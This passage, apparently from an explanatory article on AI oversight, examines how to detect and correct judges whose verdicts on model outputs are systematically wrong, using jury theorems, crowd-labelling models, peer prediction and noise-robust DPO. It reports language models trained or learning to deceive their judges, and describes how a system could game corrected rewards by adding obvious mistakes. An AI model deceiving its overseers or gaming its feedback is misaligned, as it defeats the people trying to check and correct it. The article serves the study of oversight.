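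In a smaller experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. A critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately, so the model could tell which ones were correct. But it learned only slowly to persuade the judge, which the researchers put down to a stubborn judge or noisy feedback. An honest debater facing a judge with a firm misconception would have the same difficulty, while the opponent would only have to agree with what the judge already believed.

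## Can agreement among judges reveal that they are wrong?

Agreement alone can't reveal that judges are wrong. When several people judge the same outputs, the pattern of agreement can show that their verdicts share a common influence, and it can expose a judge who tends to disagree with the rest. But it can't show whether the majority tends to be right or wrong. Finding that out requires information beyond the verdicts, such as one judge's proven record.

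### Condorcet's theorem in both directions

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each member of a group chooses between two answers, and each is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

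| Number of judges | Majority right, if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

To see why, suppose two judges join an odd-sized group. They change the result only if one side led by a single vote and both new judges vote against it. In that case the other votes cancel out, so one judge's vote decided the original result. The new judges correct a mistake if that judge was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right answer with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half.

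The theorem assumes that judges err independently, which is rarely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that secret voting stops people from copying each other but doesn't make their errors independent. They may still have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same method or worked in the same noisy room. People checking an AI system's answer all read the same text, so a persuasive mistake can mislead most of them.

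For example, suppose judges are right 65% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. Their average accuracy is 59%. A majority of 101 judges is right about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always right on the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones. If the judges' errors were independent across all questions, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Adding judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because the group "cannot beat the facts" that its members share (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

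The size of the majority doesn't show whether the judges are wrong either. Votes split about 65 to 35 on both kinds of question, but the majority is wrong on the misleading ones. If 75% of judges chose the wrong answer on those questions, the largest majorities would be for wrong answers.

Applying the theorem separately to narrow classes of question could make the judges' remaining errors independent, but in some of those classes, most judges will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, because independence is plausible only for narrowly defined cases, while the assumption that people are usually right is plausible only for broad ones.

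### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A majority vote counts every judge equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. They developed it to infer patients' true responses from inconsistent records, and their model has since become a standard tool for crowdsourcing, in which many online workers label the same items.

In the simplest version, judge i is right with probability p_i on every question, and judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

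agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The formula becomes simpler if we write each judge's accuracy as d = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one who is always wrong. On two-way questions with the same accuracy for both answers, d is the judge's discrimination. Then

2 × agreement − 1 = d₁d₂.

Three judges are enough to solve for all the accuracies. Suppose the first and second agree on 54% of questions, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 53%. The three products are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.06. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

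d₁² = 0.08 × 0.12 / 0.06 = 0.16.

So d₁ is either 0.4 or −0.4. If it is 0.4, the three judges are right 70%, 60% and 65% of the time. If it is −0.4, they are right 30%, 40% and 35% of the time. Each pair of judges would agree equally often in both cases.

More data can't show whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, note that reversing the correct answer to every question, and replacing each probability of being right with the probability of being wrong, leaves the distribution of the judges' answers unchanged. That distribution includes how often all three judges agree, and the result holds even if accuracy varies from question to question.

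A fuller version of the model allows for response bias. It gives each judge a table, called a confusion matrix, with the probability of every possible verdict for every true answer. A judge who approves 80% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones is then described by both numbers instead of a single accuracy. The ambiguity remains, because the method separates outputs into two groups but can't determine which group is right. With three possible answers the ambiguity is larger, because there are six ways to assign the labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) recovers the tables only up to a relabelling of the answers, and settles the labels by assuming that some of the annotators are reasonably well trained.

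Shared errors can distort the method's estimates in another way. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes ten sources of labels, five of which always give the same answer as each other and are right half the time. The other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five copies are right 100% of the time and the five good sources 50%. This happens because the copies always agree with each other, while the good sources agree with them only about half the time.

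Software can help correct errors that only some of the judges share. Ratner and colleagues' program looks for pairs of sources that agree more than the model can explain, without needing the right answers. But if all the judges prefer longer answers, length itself can explain their agreement, and the model may estimate which answers are longer rather than which are right.

### Assumptions that fix the direction

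According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2015), researchers typically choose between the two readings by assuming that every judge is right at least half the time, that the judges are right at least half the time on average, or that one particular judge is right at least half the time.

Shah and colleagues make an even stronger assumption, that every worker does at least as well as a guesser on every question. They defend it with studies in which crowdsourcing workers did no worse than chance. The assumption may be reasonable for simple labelling tasks, but people fall well below chance on some questions, as Koriat's students did on misleading general-knowledge questions.

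Assuming that the judges' average accuracy is above one half is less demanding, because it allows some judges to be wrong more often than right. But it rules out this section's case, in which the crowd as a whole is wrong. If the three judges are right 30%, 40% and 35% of the time, their average is 35%. A method that requires an average above one half will report accuracies of 70%, 60% and 65% and return the wrong answers, and nothing in the data will contradict it.

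One trusted judge is enough to reveal whether the other judges are right, even if all of them are reversed. Suppose the others' combined answers are either all right or all wrong, and nobody knows which. If the trusted judge is right only 60% of the time and answers 100 questions, there is about a 97% chance that most of their answers will match the correct set. The judge doesn't need to be very accurate because they only have to settle which of two sets of answers is correct. Gold items, which have known answers, can serve the same purpose.

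However, the trusted judge has to be better than random on the questions being judged. Someone who checks ordinary outputs well may still prefer errors that training has optimised for approval. The trusted judge's mistakes also have to be independent of the other judges' mistakes, because an expert who shares their misconception would appear to confirm the wrong interpretation.

Knowing the base rate can also help. If developers know that about 80% of a system's outputs are right, they can reject an interpretation of the judgments in which only 20% are. But often they are using the judges to find out how accurate the system is. The base rate doesn't help in paired comparisons, because the right answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

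### Finding a reversed minority

Agreement is more useful when most judges are reliable and a few are reversed. Suppose two judges are right 70% of the time and a third is right 20% of the time. The first two agree on 58% of questions, but the third agrees with each of them on only 38%. This shows that the third judge differs from the other two, and assuming average accuracy is above one half, the model correctly classifies the third judge as reversed.

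| Use of the third judge | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count the vote as given | 57% |
| Ignore it (and toss a coin if the others disagree) | 70% |
| Invert it | 83% |

Discarding a reversed judge therefore wastes information.

The same record would arise if the first two judges were right 30% of the time and the third 80%. The dissenting judge would then be the only reliable one, and the method would invert the most accurate verdicts. This can happen when one expert avoids a mistake that the other judges share.

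Some workers may deliberately coordinate their wrong answers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows these adversaries to behave in any way, as long as they don't see the honest workers' responses. Its method assumes that honest workers are better than random and independent of each other given the right answer. The table of agreement rates among honest workers then has a simple mathematical pattern, which the method uses to sort workers into two groups. To decide which group is honest, it also needs to know either that most workers are honest or that one particular worker is.

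The method then combines the suspected adversaries' answers into a single set of labels, which it treats as coming from one extra worker. This keeps any information they supply without letting them outvote everyone else.

Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on artificial data and on six real crowdsourcing datasets with simulated adversaries. When they assumed an honest majority, the method generally stayed accurate until about half of the workers were adversaries. With one trusted worker, it was the most accurate of the methods tested for most shares of adversaries, including some above one half.

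The method did worst when the adversaries gave wrong answers on only some items. In one test on artificial data, 30% of the workers gave the same wrong answer on chosen items and imitated honest workers on the rest. When the chosen items were a small share of the total, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. Honest people who share a misconception about one narrow topic would answer in much the same way, reliably on most questions but wrong together on a few.

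### Asking judges to predict each other

The methods above need judges to answer many questions, and they use only the answers. Another approach asks judges for additional information, such as how confident they are. But giving more weight to confident answers would strengthen the errors on questions like Koriat's misleading ones.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to predict how others will vote, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. The method can handle a single question without a record of anyone's past performance. The paper suggests using it for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit and for legal and historical disputes.

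Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and more famous. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) quotes the researchers' account, in which only about a third of a group of MIT students got this right. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, predictions help because people who know that the answer is no can also imagine that many others will say yes, whereas those who say yes have less reason to expect disagreement.

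In a simple model of how this works, everyone starts out thinking, from general knowledge, that Philadelphia is 75% likely to be the capital. Each person also has a private hint, such as a half-remembered fact. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would have a hint that points to yes, but because it isn't, only two thirds do. People know both rates but not which one applies, and they use the rules of probability to combine their hint with the general knowledge.

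| | People who vote yes | People who vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 67% | 33% |
| Confidence in their own answer | 80% | 53% |
| Share of yes votes they predict | 85% | 78% |

The majority wrongly votes "yes" and is more confident than the minority. But people predicted, on average, that 83% would vote "yes", and only 67% do. "No" gets 33% of the vote instead of the predicted 17%, so the rule correctly chooses "no".

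The rule gives the right answer whether or not Philadelphia is the capital. Nobody is certain which rate applies, so every prediction falls between 67% and 90%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share of yes votes is 67%, which is below the average prediction. If it were the capital, the share would be 90%, which is above the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues prove a more general result, and show that choosing the most popular or the most confident answer can fail under the same assumptions.

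In tests reported by MIT, the method made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. That is a useful improvement, but most of the errors remain. One likely reason is that real people may not know how common an error is.

The rule also can't correct every crowd that votes for the wrong answer. It works in the example because the right answer attracts more votes than it would if it were wrong. People say yes 90% of the time if yes is right and 67% of the time if it is wrong, so their discrimination is +0.23. The majority is wrong because people have a strong response bias towards yes, and the rule removes the effect of that bias.

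Judges with negative discrimination break this condition. Suppose judges approve 80% of correct outputs and 90% of outputs with hidden flaws, and predict 84% approval for any output. A majority vote would approve both kinds, but this rule accepts the flawed outputs, because they get more approval than predicted, and rejects the correct ones, because they get less.

Prelec and colleagues assume that voters understand how votes relate to the truth, so their theory excludes this case. A judge who knew the two approval rates would treat their own inclination to approve as slight evidence of a flaw, but people who fall for persuasive errors usually don't know that they do. The rule also can't work if a flaw fools everyone, because then there is no informed minority that could be larger than expected.

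### Peer prediction between language models

Economists have designed similar methods, known as peer prediction, to encourage people to answer honestly when nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply one of them to AI systems. Several language models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns

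score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

The score is positive if one answer made the other easier to predict. Every participant takes a turn in each role, and the method averages the scores. It doesn't need an answer key, and the expert doesn't have to decide who is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives higher rewards on average. If starting beliefs differ, they prove an approximate version of this result for large groups of participants and experts drawn from the same population.

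The groups may have to be very large. The researchers' formula for group size depends on how much one answer can reveal about another and on how far beliefs differ. For yes-or-no answers, if these two quantities add up to 1, the formula requires over 600 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that lying gains at most 0.1. Their training experiment used four participants and one expert.

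The guarantee concerns honesty rather than correctness. Suppose two participants each have a belief that is right 70% of the time, independently, on balanced yes/no questions. If both report what they believe, they agree 58% of the time and earn about 0.013 per question on average. If one of them always reports the opposite, they agree 42% of the time, and the liar loses about 0.039 per question. But if both report the opposite, they again agree 58% of the time and earn the same as honest participants. Two honest participants whose beliefs are right only 30% of the time also agree 58% of the time and earn the same amount. This is the same sign ambiguity as in the Dawid–Skene model.

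Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest from the start.

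In other tests, the scores identified deceptive participants best when the expert was much smaller than the participants, whereas AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers think the scores work better with a weak expert because it can't work out the answer itself and so relies more on what it reads. Honest answers then improve its predictions more, and deceptive ones harm them more. The researchers found the same trend with the misleading question-answering model from the 2024 RLHF experiment, which had learned to argue deceptively through training rather than being instructed to.

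The next table shows a further test, which correlated the scores with actual correctness across individual answers for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. All the correlations are low, partly because correctness is binary, but their signs are informative.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| 360 million | +0.10 | −0.01 |
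| 0.5 billion | +0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | +0.24 |

With the largest expert, peer prediction was itself worse than random, giving higher scores to wrong answers than to right ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, perhaps because models share more misconceptions there. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers, but this means the method needs some ground truth in practice.

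### When the liars are in the majority

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover a participant who lies alone but not participants who collude. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were.

A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. It still favoured honesty when half of the participants were deceptive, though the results were mixed when three out of four were. Smaller experts also did better in other tests, which used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different developers. Peer prediction therefore does more than reward answers that resemble the majority's.

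The extra information probably comes from the expert. Language models learn from text in which true statements are usually more common than their opposites, so an expert may find honest answers more useful even when they aren't in the majority. This can fix the direction if the expert has learned roughly the right associations, but it isn't reliable if the expert shares the participants' mistake.

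People who share a misconception can cause the same problem without colluding, because even their honest answers can make each other's wrong answers easy to predict. A bonus for predictable answers would then encourage the few who know the right answer to hide it.

### Searching for truth inside a model

Instead of comparing judges, researchers can look for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They give the model each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with no. A simple formula called a probe converts the activations into a probability that each version is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible:

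loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. The second term penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to everything.

A probe that gives the true version 0.9 and the false one 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that swaps these values. The loss rewards consistency, which the swap doesn't change. Burns and colleagues evaluated both directions and reported the higher accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires the right answers.

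They also suggested a way to find the direction without labels, using statements joined by "and". If two unrelated statements are each true half the time, both are true only a quarter of the time. A probe that points the right way should therefore classify about 25% of the combined statements as true, while a reversed one would classify about 75% as true. But this only shows which end of the probe's scale means "true". It wouldn't expose a false belief, because someone who is wrong about both statements can still combine them correctly.

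The probe may not be measuring truth. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that many other features satisfy the same consistency conditions. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, the probe often learned to detect which word they had added. A similar problem arises when judges all prefer long answers, because the method treats whatever explains their agreement as the truth.

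*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a newer method that searches for a set of labels instead of a probe. The model should be able to predict each label from all the others, and the labels should not logically contradict each other. The researchers then train the model on these labels. On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels.

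The score that guides the search contains no ground truth, so something else has to distinguish the correct labels from their exact reverse. The meaning of the labels can help, because a pretrained model already associates the word "True" with true statements, and a completely reversed set should be harder for it to predict. Logical rules can also help. If three solutions to a mathematics problem reach different answers, at most one can be correct, so a reversed set in which two are labeled correct breaks the rule. For comparisons between two answers, however, the only rule is that A and B can't each be better than the other, and a fully reversed ranking satisfies it too.

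In those cases, the direction depends on what the model learned before the search began. That may be a better guide than the judges if the model doesn't share their mistakes. But its training text came largely from people, so it may have learned popular misconceptions too. Wen and colleagues also found that the method fails when the model doesn't already understand the concept. It did no better than guessing when the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun.

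## How can reversed judgements be found and corrected when some answers are known?

Developers can find reversed judges by testing judges on gold items, whose answers are known. A few hundred items are usually enough to tell whether a judge is right more or less than half the time on one kind of case. Correcting the verdicts is harder when a judge is reversed on only some kinds of case.

### How many gold items a test needs

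Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers only 45% of the time. On a small test, luck could easily lift the score above 50%. With n items, the standard error of the score is about 0.5/√n. The score lands on the wrong side of 50% less than 5% of the time if the five-point gap is at least 1.645 standard errors, so

n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 270.

This calculation assumes the score is normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that assumption, and it limits the chance of landing on the wrong side to e^(−2n × 0.05²), which falls to 5% at about 600 items.

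| Judge's distance from 50% | Items needed (normal approximation) | Items needed (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 17 | 38 |
| 10 points | 68 | 150 |
| 5 points | 270 | 600 |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 3,700 |

Developers therefore need only a few items with known answers to detect a strong reversal. But these numbers of items only make it likely that the judge's score falls on the correct side of 50%. For an 80% chance that a judge with a true accuracy of 45% scores significantly below 50%, developers need about 620 items.

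For yes/no verdicts, the gold set should contain equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Accuracy five points above or below 50% then corresponds to a discrimination of 0.10 or −0.10. About 135 of the 270 items must be wrong outputs, and if only 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, experts would have to check about 1,350 to find that many.

Every subset needs its own gold items. Testing ten subjects takes 2,700 items, which still leaves a 40% chance of misclassifying at least one subject. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 660 items per subject. The items must also be different from one another, just as lie-detection experiments need many speakers. If developers find a bad subset by searching through the gold results, they need fresh items to confirm it, since some subset will look bad by chance.

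### A good judge of a better system

Gold items should come from the system the judge is checking, because a judge who knows most of the answers can still have negative discrimination on that system's outputs. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 two-option questions, wrong about the other 20, and approves an AI system's answer whenever it matches their own. The system answers those 80 correctly, along with half of the other 20. The judge approves 80 of the system's 90 right answers and all 10 of its wrong ones, because on those 10 the system makes the same mistake as the judge. The judge's discrimination is therefore −0.11 (80/90 − 10/10).

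A perfect system would earn 80% approval from this judge, less than the 90% that the flawed system earns. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, on two-option questions, a judge ranks systems in exactly the reverse of their true order if they are all right wherever the judge is right. With more options, the effect is weaker. In their experiment, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a multiple-choice knowledge test, judged the ten best models on that test and scrambled their ranking but did not fully reverse it.

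Developers can use gold items to correct a system's overall score. They take the judge's average approval over many outputs and add the average of truth minus verdict on the gold items. A refined version weights the judge's verdicts by how strongly they correlate with the truth. The weight is negative for a reversed judge, so developers don't have to decide separately whether to flip the verdicts.

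Dorner and colleagues show that with the judge's verdicts, each gold item is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) gold items without them, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth. A judge with a correlation of −0.6 is as useful as one with +0.6, and either makes 100 gold items worth at most 156. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system, its verdicts can at most double the value of the gold items. The result applies to human judges as well as AI ones.

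This estimates how often a system is right, but not which individual verdicts are wrong. Training needs the individual verdicts.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores each answer by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began. The margin between two answers is

m = k × [ln(new/old probability of the chosen answer) − ln(new/old probability of the rejected answer)],

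where k is a constant that the developers set. Training minimises the loss ln(1 + e^−m), which shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. If the label is wrong, the same loss pushes the model towards the worse answer.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for labels that flip at random with a known probability η. They calculate the loss for the label as recorded and again with the two answers swapped, then combine them:

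robust loss = [(1 − η) × recorded loss − η × swapped loss] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. The true label's loss has weight (1 − η)² − η² = 1 − 2η, which cancels the denominator, and the false label's terms cancel each other.

Now suppose the judge is wrong 80% of the time. Setting η = 0.8 gives

(0.2 × recorded loss − 0.8 × swapped loss) / (−0.6) = (0.8 × swapped loss − 0.2 × recorded loss) / 0.6.

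The right-hand side is what developers would get by flipping every label and then assuming a flip rate of 0.2.

The theorems in *Provably Robust DPO* assume that η is below one half. The algebra above holds for any η except exactly one half. When η is above one half, flipping every label brings it below one half, where the theorems apply.

The correction becomes useless in practice as the flip rate η approaches one half. The flips add variance of m² × η(1 − η)/(1 − 2η)² to the loss. The factor multiplying m² is 0.44 at a flip rate of 0.2, 6 at 0.4, 25 at 0.45 and 625 at 0.49. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the data needed for a given quality grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so a flip rate of 0.4 requires 25 times as much data as clean labels, and 0.45 requires 100 times as much.

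Assuming a flip rate on the wrong side of one half is worse than having too little data. If developers assume a rate of 0.4 and the true rate is 0.6, the robust loss on average exactly equals the loss with every correct label reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed rate, η, by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But if the same judge labelled the held-out data, developers need gold items to tell which side of one half is correct.

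The correction can work very well when it uses the right error rate. In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment model supplied the ground truth. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels.

### Finding individual labels to reverse

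A single flip rate doesn't help with a judge who is reliable on most cases and reversed on a few. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an early remedy, which was to train ten reward models on the same preferences and measure how strongly they agreed with each recorded label. A reward model trained only on the 20% of labels with the least agreement did worse than random, and flipping those labels improved the results. The method works only if the ten models, which learned from the same labels, mostly identify the wrong ones correctly.

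Newer methods build the correction into DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that the recorded preference is reversed, using features such as the lengths of the two answers. When that probability exceeds one half, training moves the model away from the recorded choice instead of towards it.

They tested this by flipping the label on every pair that a simulated error model marked as highly error-prone. On a dataset with clear differences between the answers, flipping 40% of the labels cut ordinary DPO's accuracy from 98.9% to 58.6%, but their method still reached 98.8%. This is good evidence that developers can correct a reversed subset if they know which features identify it. However, the simulated errors depended on the same kinds of features that the method uses, and real errors may not.

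The features also describe the pair of answers, not which one the judge chose. The method can therefore learn that judges are unreliable when one answer is much longer than the other, but not that they are wrong specifically when they choose the longer one.

Fujisawa and colleagues look for wrong labels without any clean data, by assuming that a well-fitted model will assign them very low probability. On the film-review task, their method accurately estimated the share of flipped labels when up to 20% were flipped. When 40% were flipped, the estimate was 24% with the method's standard setting. They also estimated that about 25% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences were wrong, and removing the suspect labels improved every training method they tried.

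In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each label a weight between 0 and 1. Training uses the label as given at a weight of 1, gives it no effect at one half, and reverses it at 0. They first train with ordinary DPO, then lower the weights of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts, and train again.

They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 19,852 preference pairs, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. The strongest competing method, from *PLC-DPO* (2026), estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie. The next table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's answers to those of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

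| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both newer methods held up well, but not because they had found the flipped labels. At most half of the labels that the reliability weights flagged had been flipped, and the weights caught only about 30% of the flips. The corrections in *PLC-DPO* were as likely to change a correct label as a flipped one, yet its win rates were just as good. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so part of their advantage doesn't come from finding errors.

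Reversing all the flagged labels doesn't help if no more than half of them are wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore only reduced the flagged labels' weights in this experiment. The method was much more precise in simulations that flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, where 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

A single label also provides only limited evidence of whether it was flipped. Suppose people without the error would choose the better answer in a pair 90% of the time. Even someone who knew this, and who thought the label was equally likely to be flipped or not, would misclassify it as flipped or not flipped 10% of the time.

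Luo and colleagues' method has the same sign ambiguity as unlabelled agreement, because its objective stays the same if every label is reversed and every weight changes from w to 1 − w. The method chooses between the two sets of labels by starting from a model trained on the labels as given. If most of those are wrong, it will change the right ones to wrong ones.

A minority of wrong labels can also bias that starting model if the errors follow a pattern. In simulations where flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error in the direction of the learned preferences was 0.57 with the reliability weights, barely below ordinary DPO's 0.59. With correct labels, it was 0.15. The much better result in Xu and colleagues' experiment came from a method that was given a relevant feature. Gold items can help developers identify which feature is relevant.

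### Where flipping makes things worse

A judge may be right on 80% of ordinary items but only 20% of items with a hidden flaw. The best correction then depends on how common the flawed items are and whether anyone can recognise them.

| Verdicts flipped | Accuracy if 10% of items have hidden flaws | Accuracy if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 44% |
| All | 26% | 56% |
| Only those on hidden-flaw items | 80% | 80% |

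Reversing every judgement ruins the judge's accuracy in the first case. In the second, it helps a little, but it also reverses the judge's correct judgements on ordinary items.

Flipping verdicts selectively requires a fairly precise way to recognise the items the judge tends to get wrong. Suppose 10% of items have hidden flaws, and the judge is right on 20% of those and 80% of ordinary items. A detector flags 80% of the items with hidden flaws but also 10% of the ordinary ones, so out of 1,000 items it flags 80 with hidden flaws and 90 ordinary ones. The judge is right on about 52% of this group, so flipping their verdicts would make them slightly less accurate. If the detector flagged only 5% of ordinary items, flipping would raise overall accuracy from 74% to about 76%, and reaching 80% would require a perfect detector.

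Gold items may not reveal reversed judgements, because the easiest ones to collect have answers that are simple to establish, and the judge probably does well on those too. On a test of 270 ordinary items, this judge would score about 80%, with no sign of a reversal elsewhere. Harder gold items, such as recently solved problems or planted flaws, may still differ from the errors that training produces.

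Training on the corrected verdicts changes the outputs again. When developers flip the verdicts on a group of outputs, they reward the system for whatever the judge rejects in that group. The system could earn that reward by fixing the hidden flaws in a way the judge happens to dislike, but adding an obvious mistake would be easier. The judge would correctly reject the mistake, and the flip would turn that rejection into a reward.

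Developers would therefore need new gold items from the system's latest outputs after each round of training, and would have to keep them out of training so that the system can't learn to do well on those items in particular. At 270 items per subset per round, this soon becomes expensive. Discarding the verdicts in a bad subset, or sending those cases to someone else, may be better than reversing them.

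### Changing the judging task

Developers can also try to prevent reversed verdicts by changing what judges see and do. The fact-checking study in *Human-AI Complementarity* tested several such changes on people judging AI-written sentences. The study shows what makes judges more accurate, but its judges were better than random from the start, so it doesn't show whether these changes would correct judges who start out worse than random.

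One option is to have people decide before they see the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but it may not be enough. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gave their own estimates before seeing GPT-4's answers, and were still no more accurate than if they had accepted all of them.

Hiding the AI's verdict altogether has better support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who see the AI's answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. In the fact-checking study, people over-relied on the assistant when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence avoided this and still improved accuracy.

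But the benefit of showing evidence disappeared in a later round with more practised judges. Showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than judges without help. A format that helps beginners may therefore need replacing as they improve.

In the debate experiments, critics who warned the judge about flaws helped when they were better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what they said. In a simple version of this in the fact-checking study, people saw two reports by the same assistant that argued for opposite verdicts. This stopped people from over-relying on the assistant, but it didn't make them more accurate, even when the assistant's own verdict was right. They did significantly worse than people who saw only the evidence. A stronger form of debate might have done better, because two reports from one assistant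 are hardly independent and neither side could answer the other.

Breaking an answer into smaller claims should make each one easier to check. The people who reviewed default judgments one legal requirement at a time caught most of the AI's mistakes. In the fact-checking study, the assistant split sentences into separate claims and explained its reasoning about each, but adding this to the evidence brought no significant improvement. Neither experiment compared checking small claims with checking whole answers. The fact-checking result is also weak evidence about whether splitting alone would help, because the claims came with the assistant's reasoning.

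A judge can also abstain and pass the case to someone else. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving people the evidence as well raised accuracy to 91.3%.

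Both gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they measured the gains on, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. And the people who received evidence took part later, when many had more practice. In an even later round, people without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

Abstention worked here because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Human confidence is a poor guide on the questions that matter most, since Koriat's students were more confident in their wrong answers to misleading questions than in their right ones. If judges abstained only when unsure, many of their worst verdicts would remain. Using gold items to decide which kinds of case a judge should not handle would be safer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists weighting verdicts by confidence, giving judges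 more time and letting them discuss cases as questions for research.

Judges can also get better. People without AI help scored 75.1% in the first round of the fact-checking study and 82.7% in the last. The researchers attribute this to practice, but scores may also have risen because less able judges dropped out. Gold items could speed up the learning if developers told judges which errors they had missed and then tested them on new ones. This would help a judge who misreads a particular cue, such as technical language, because the correction would apply to many cases. It would help less when the flaws a judge misses have nothing else in common.
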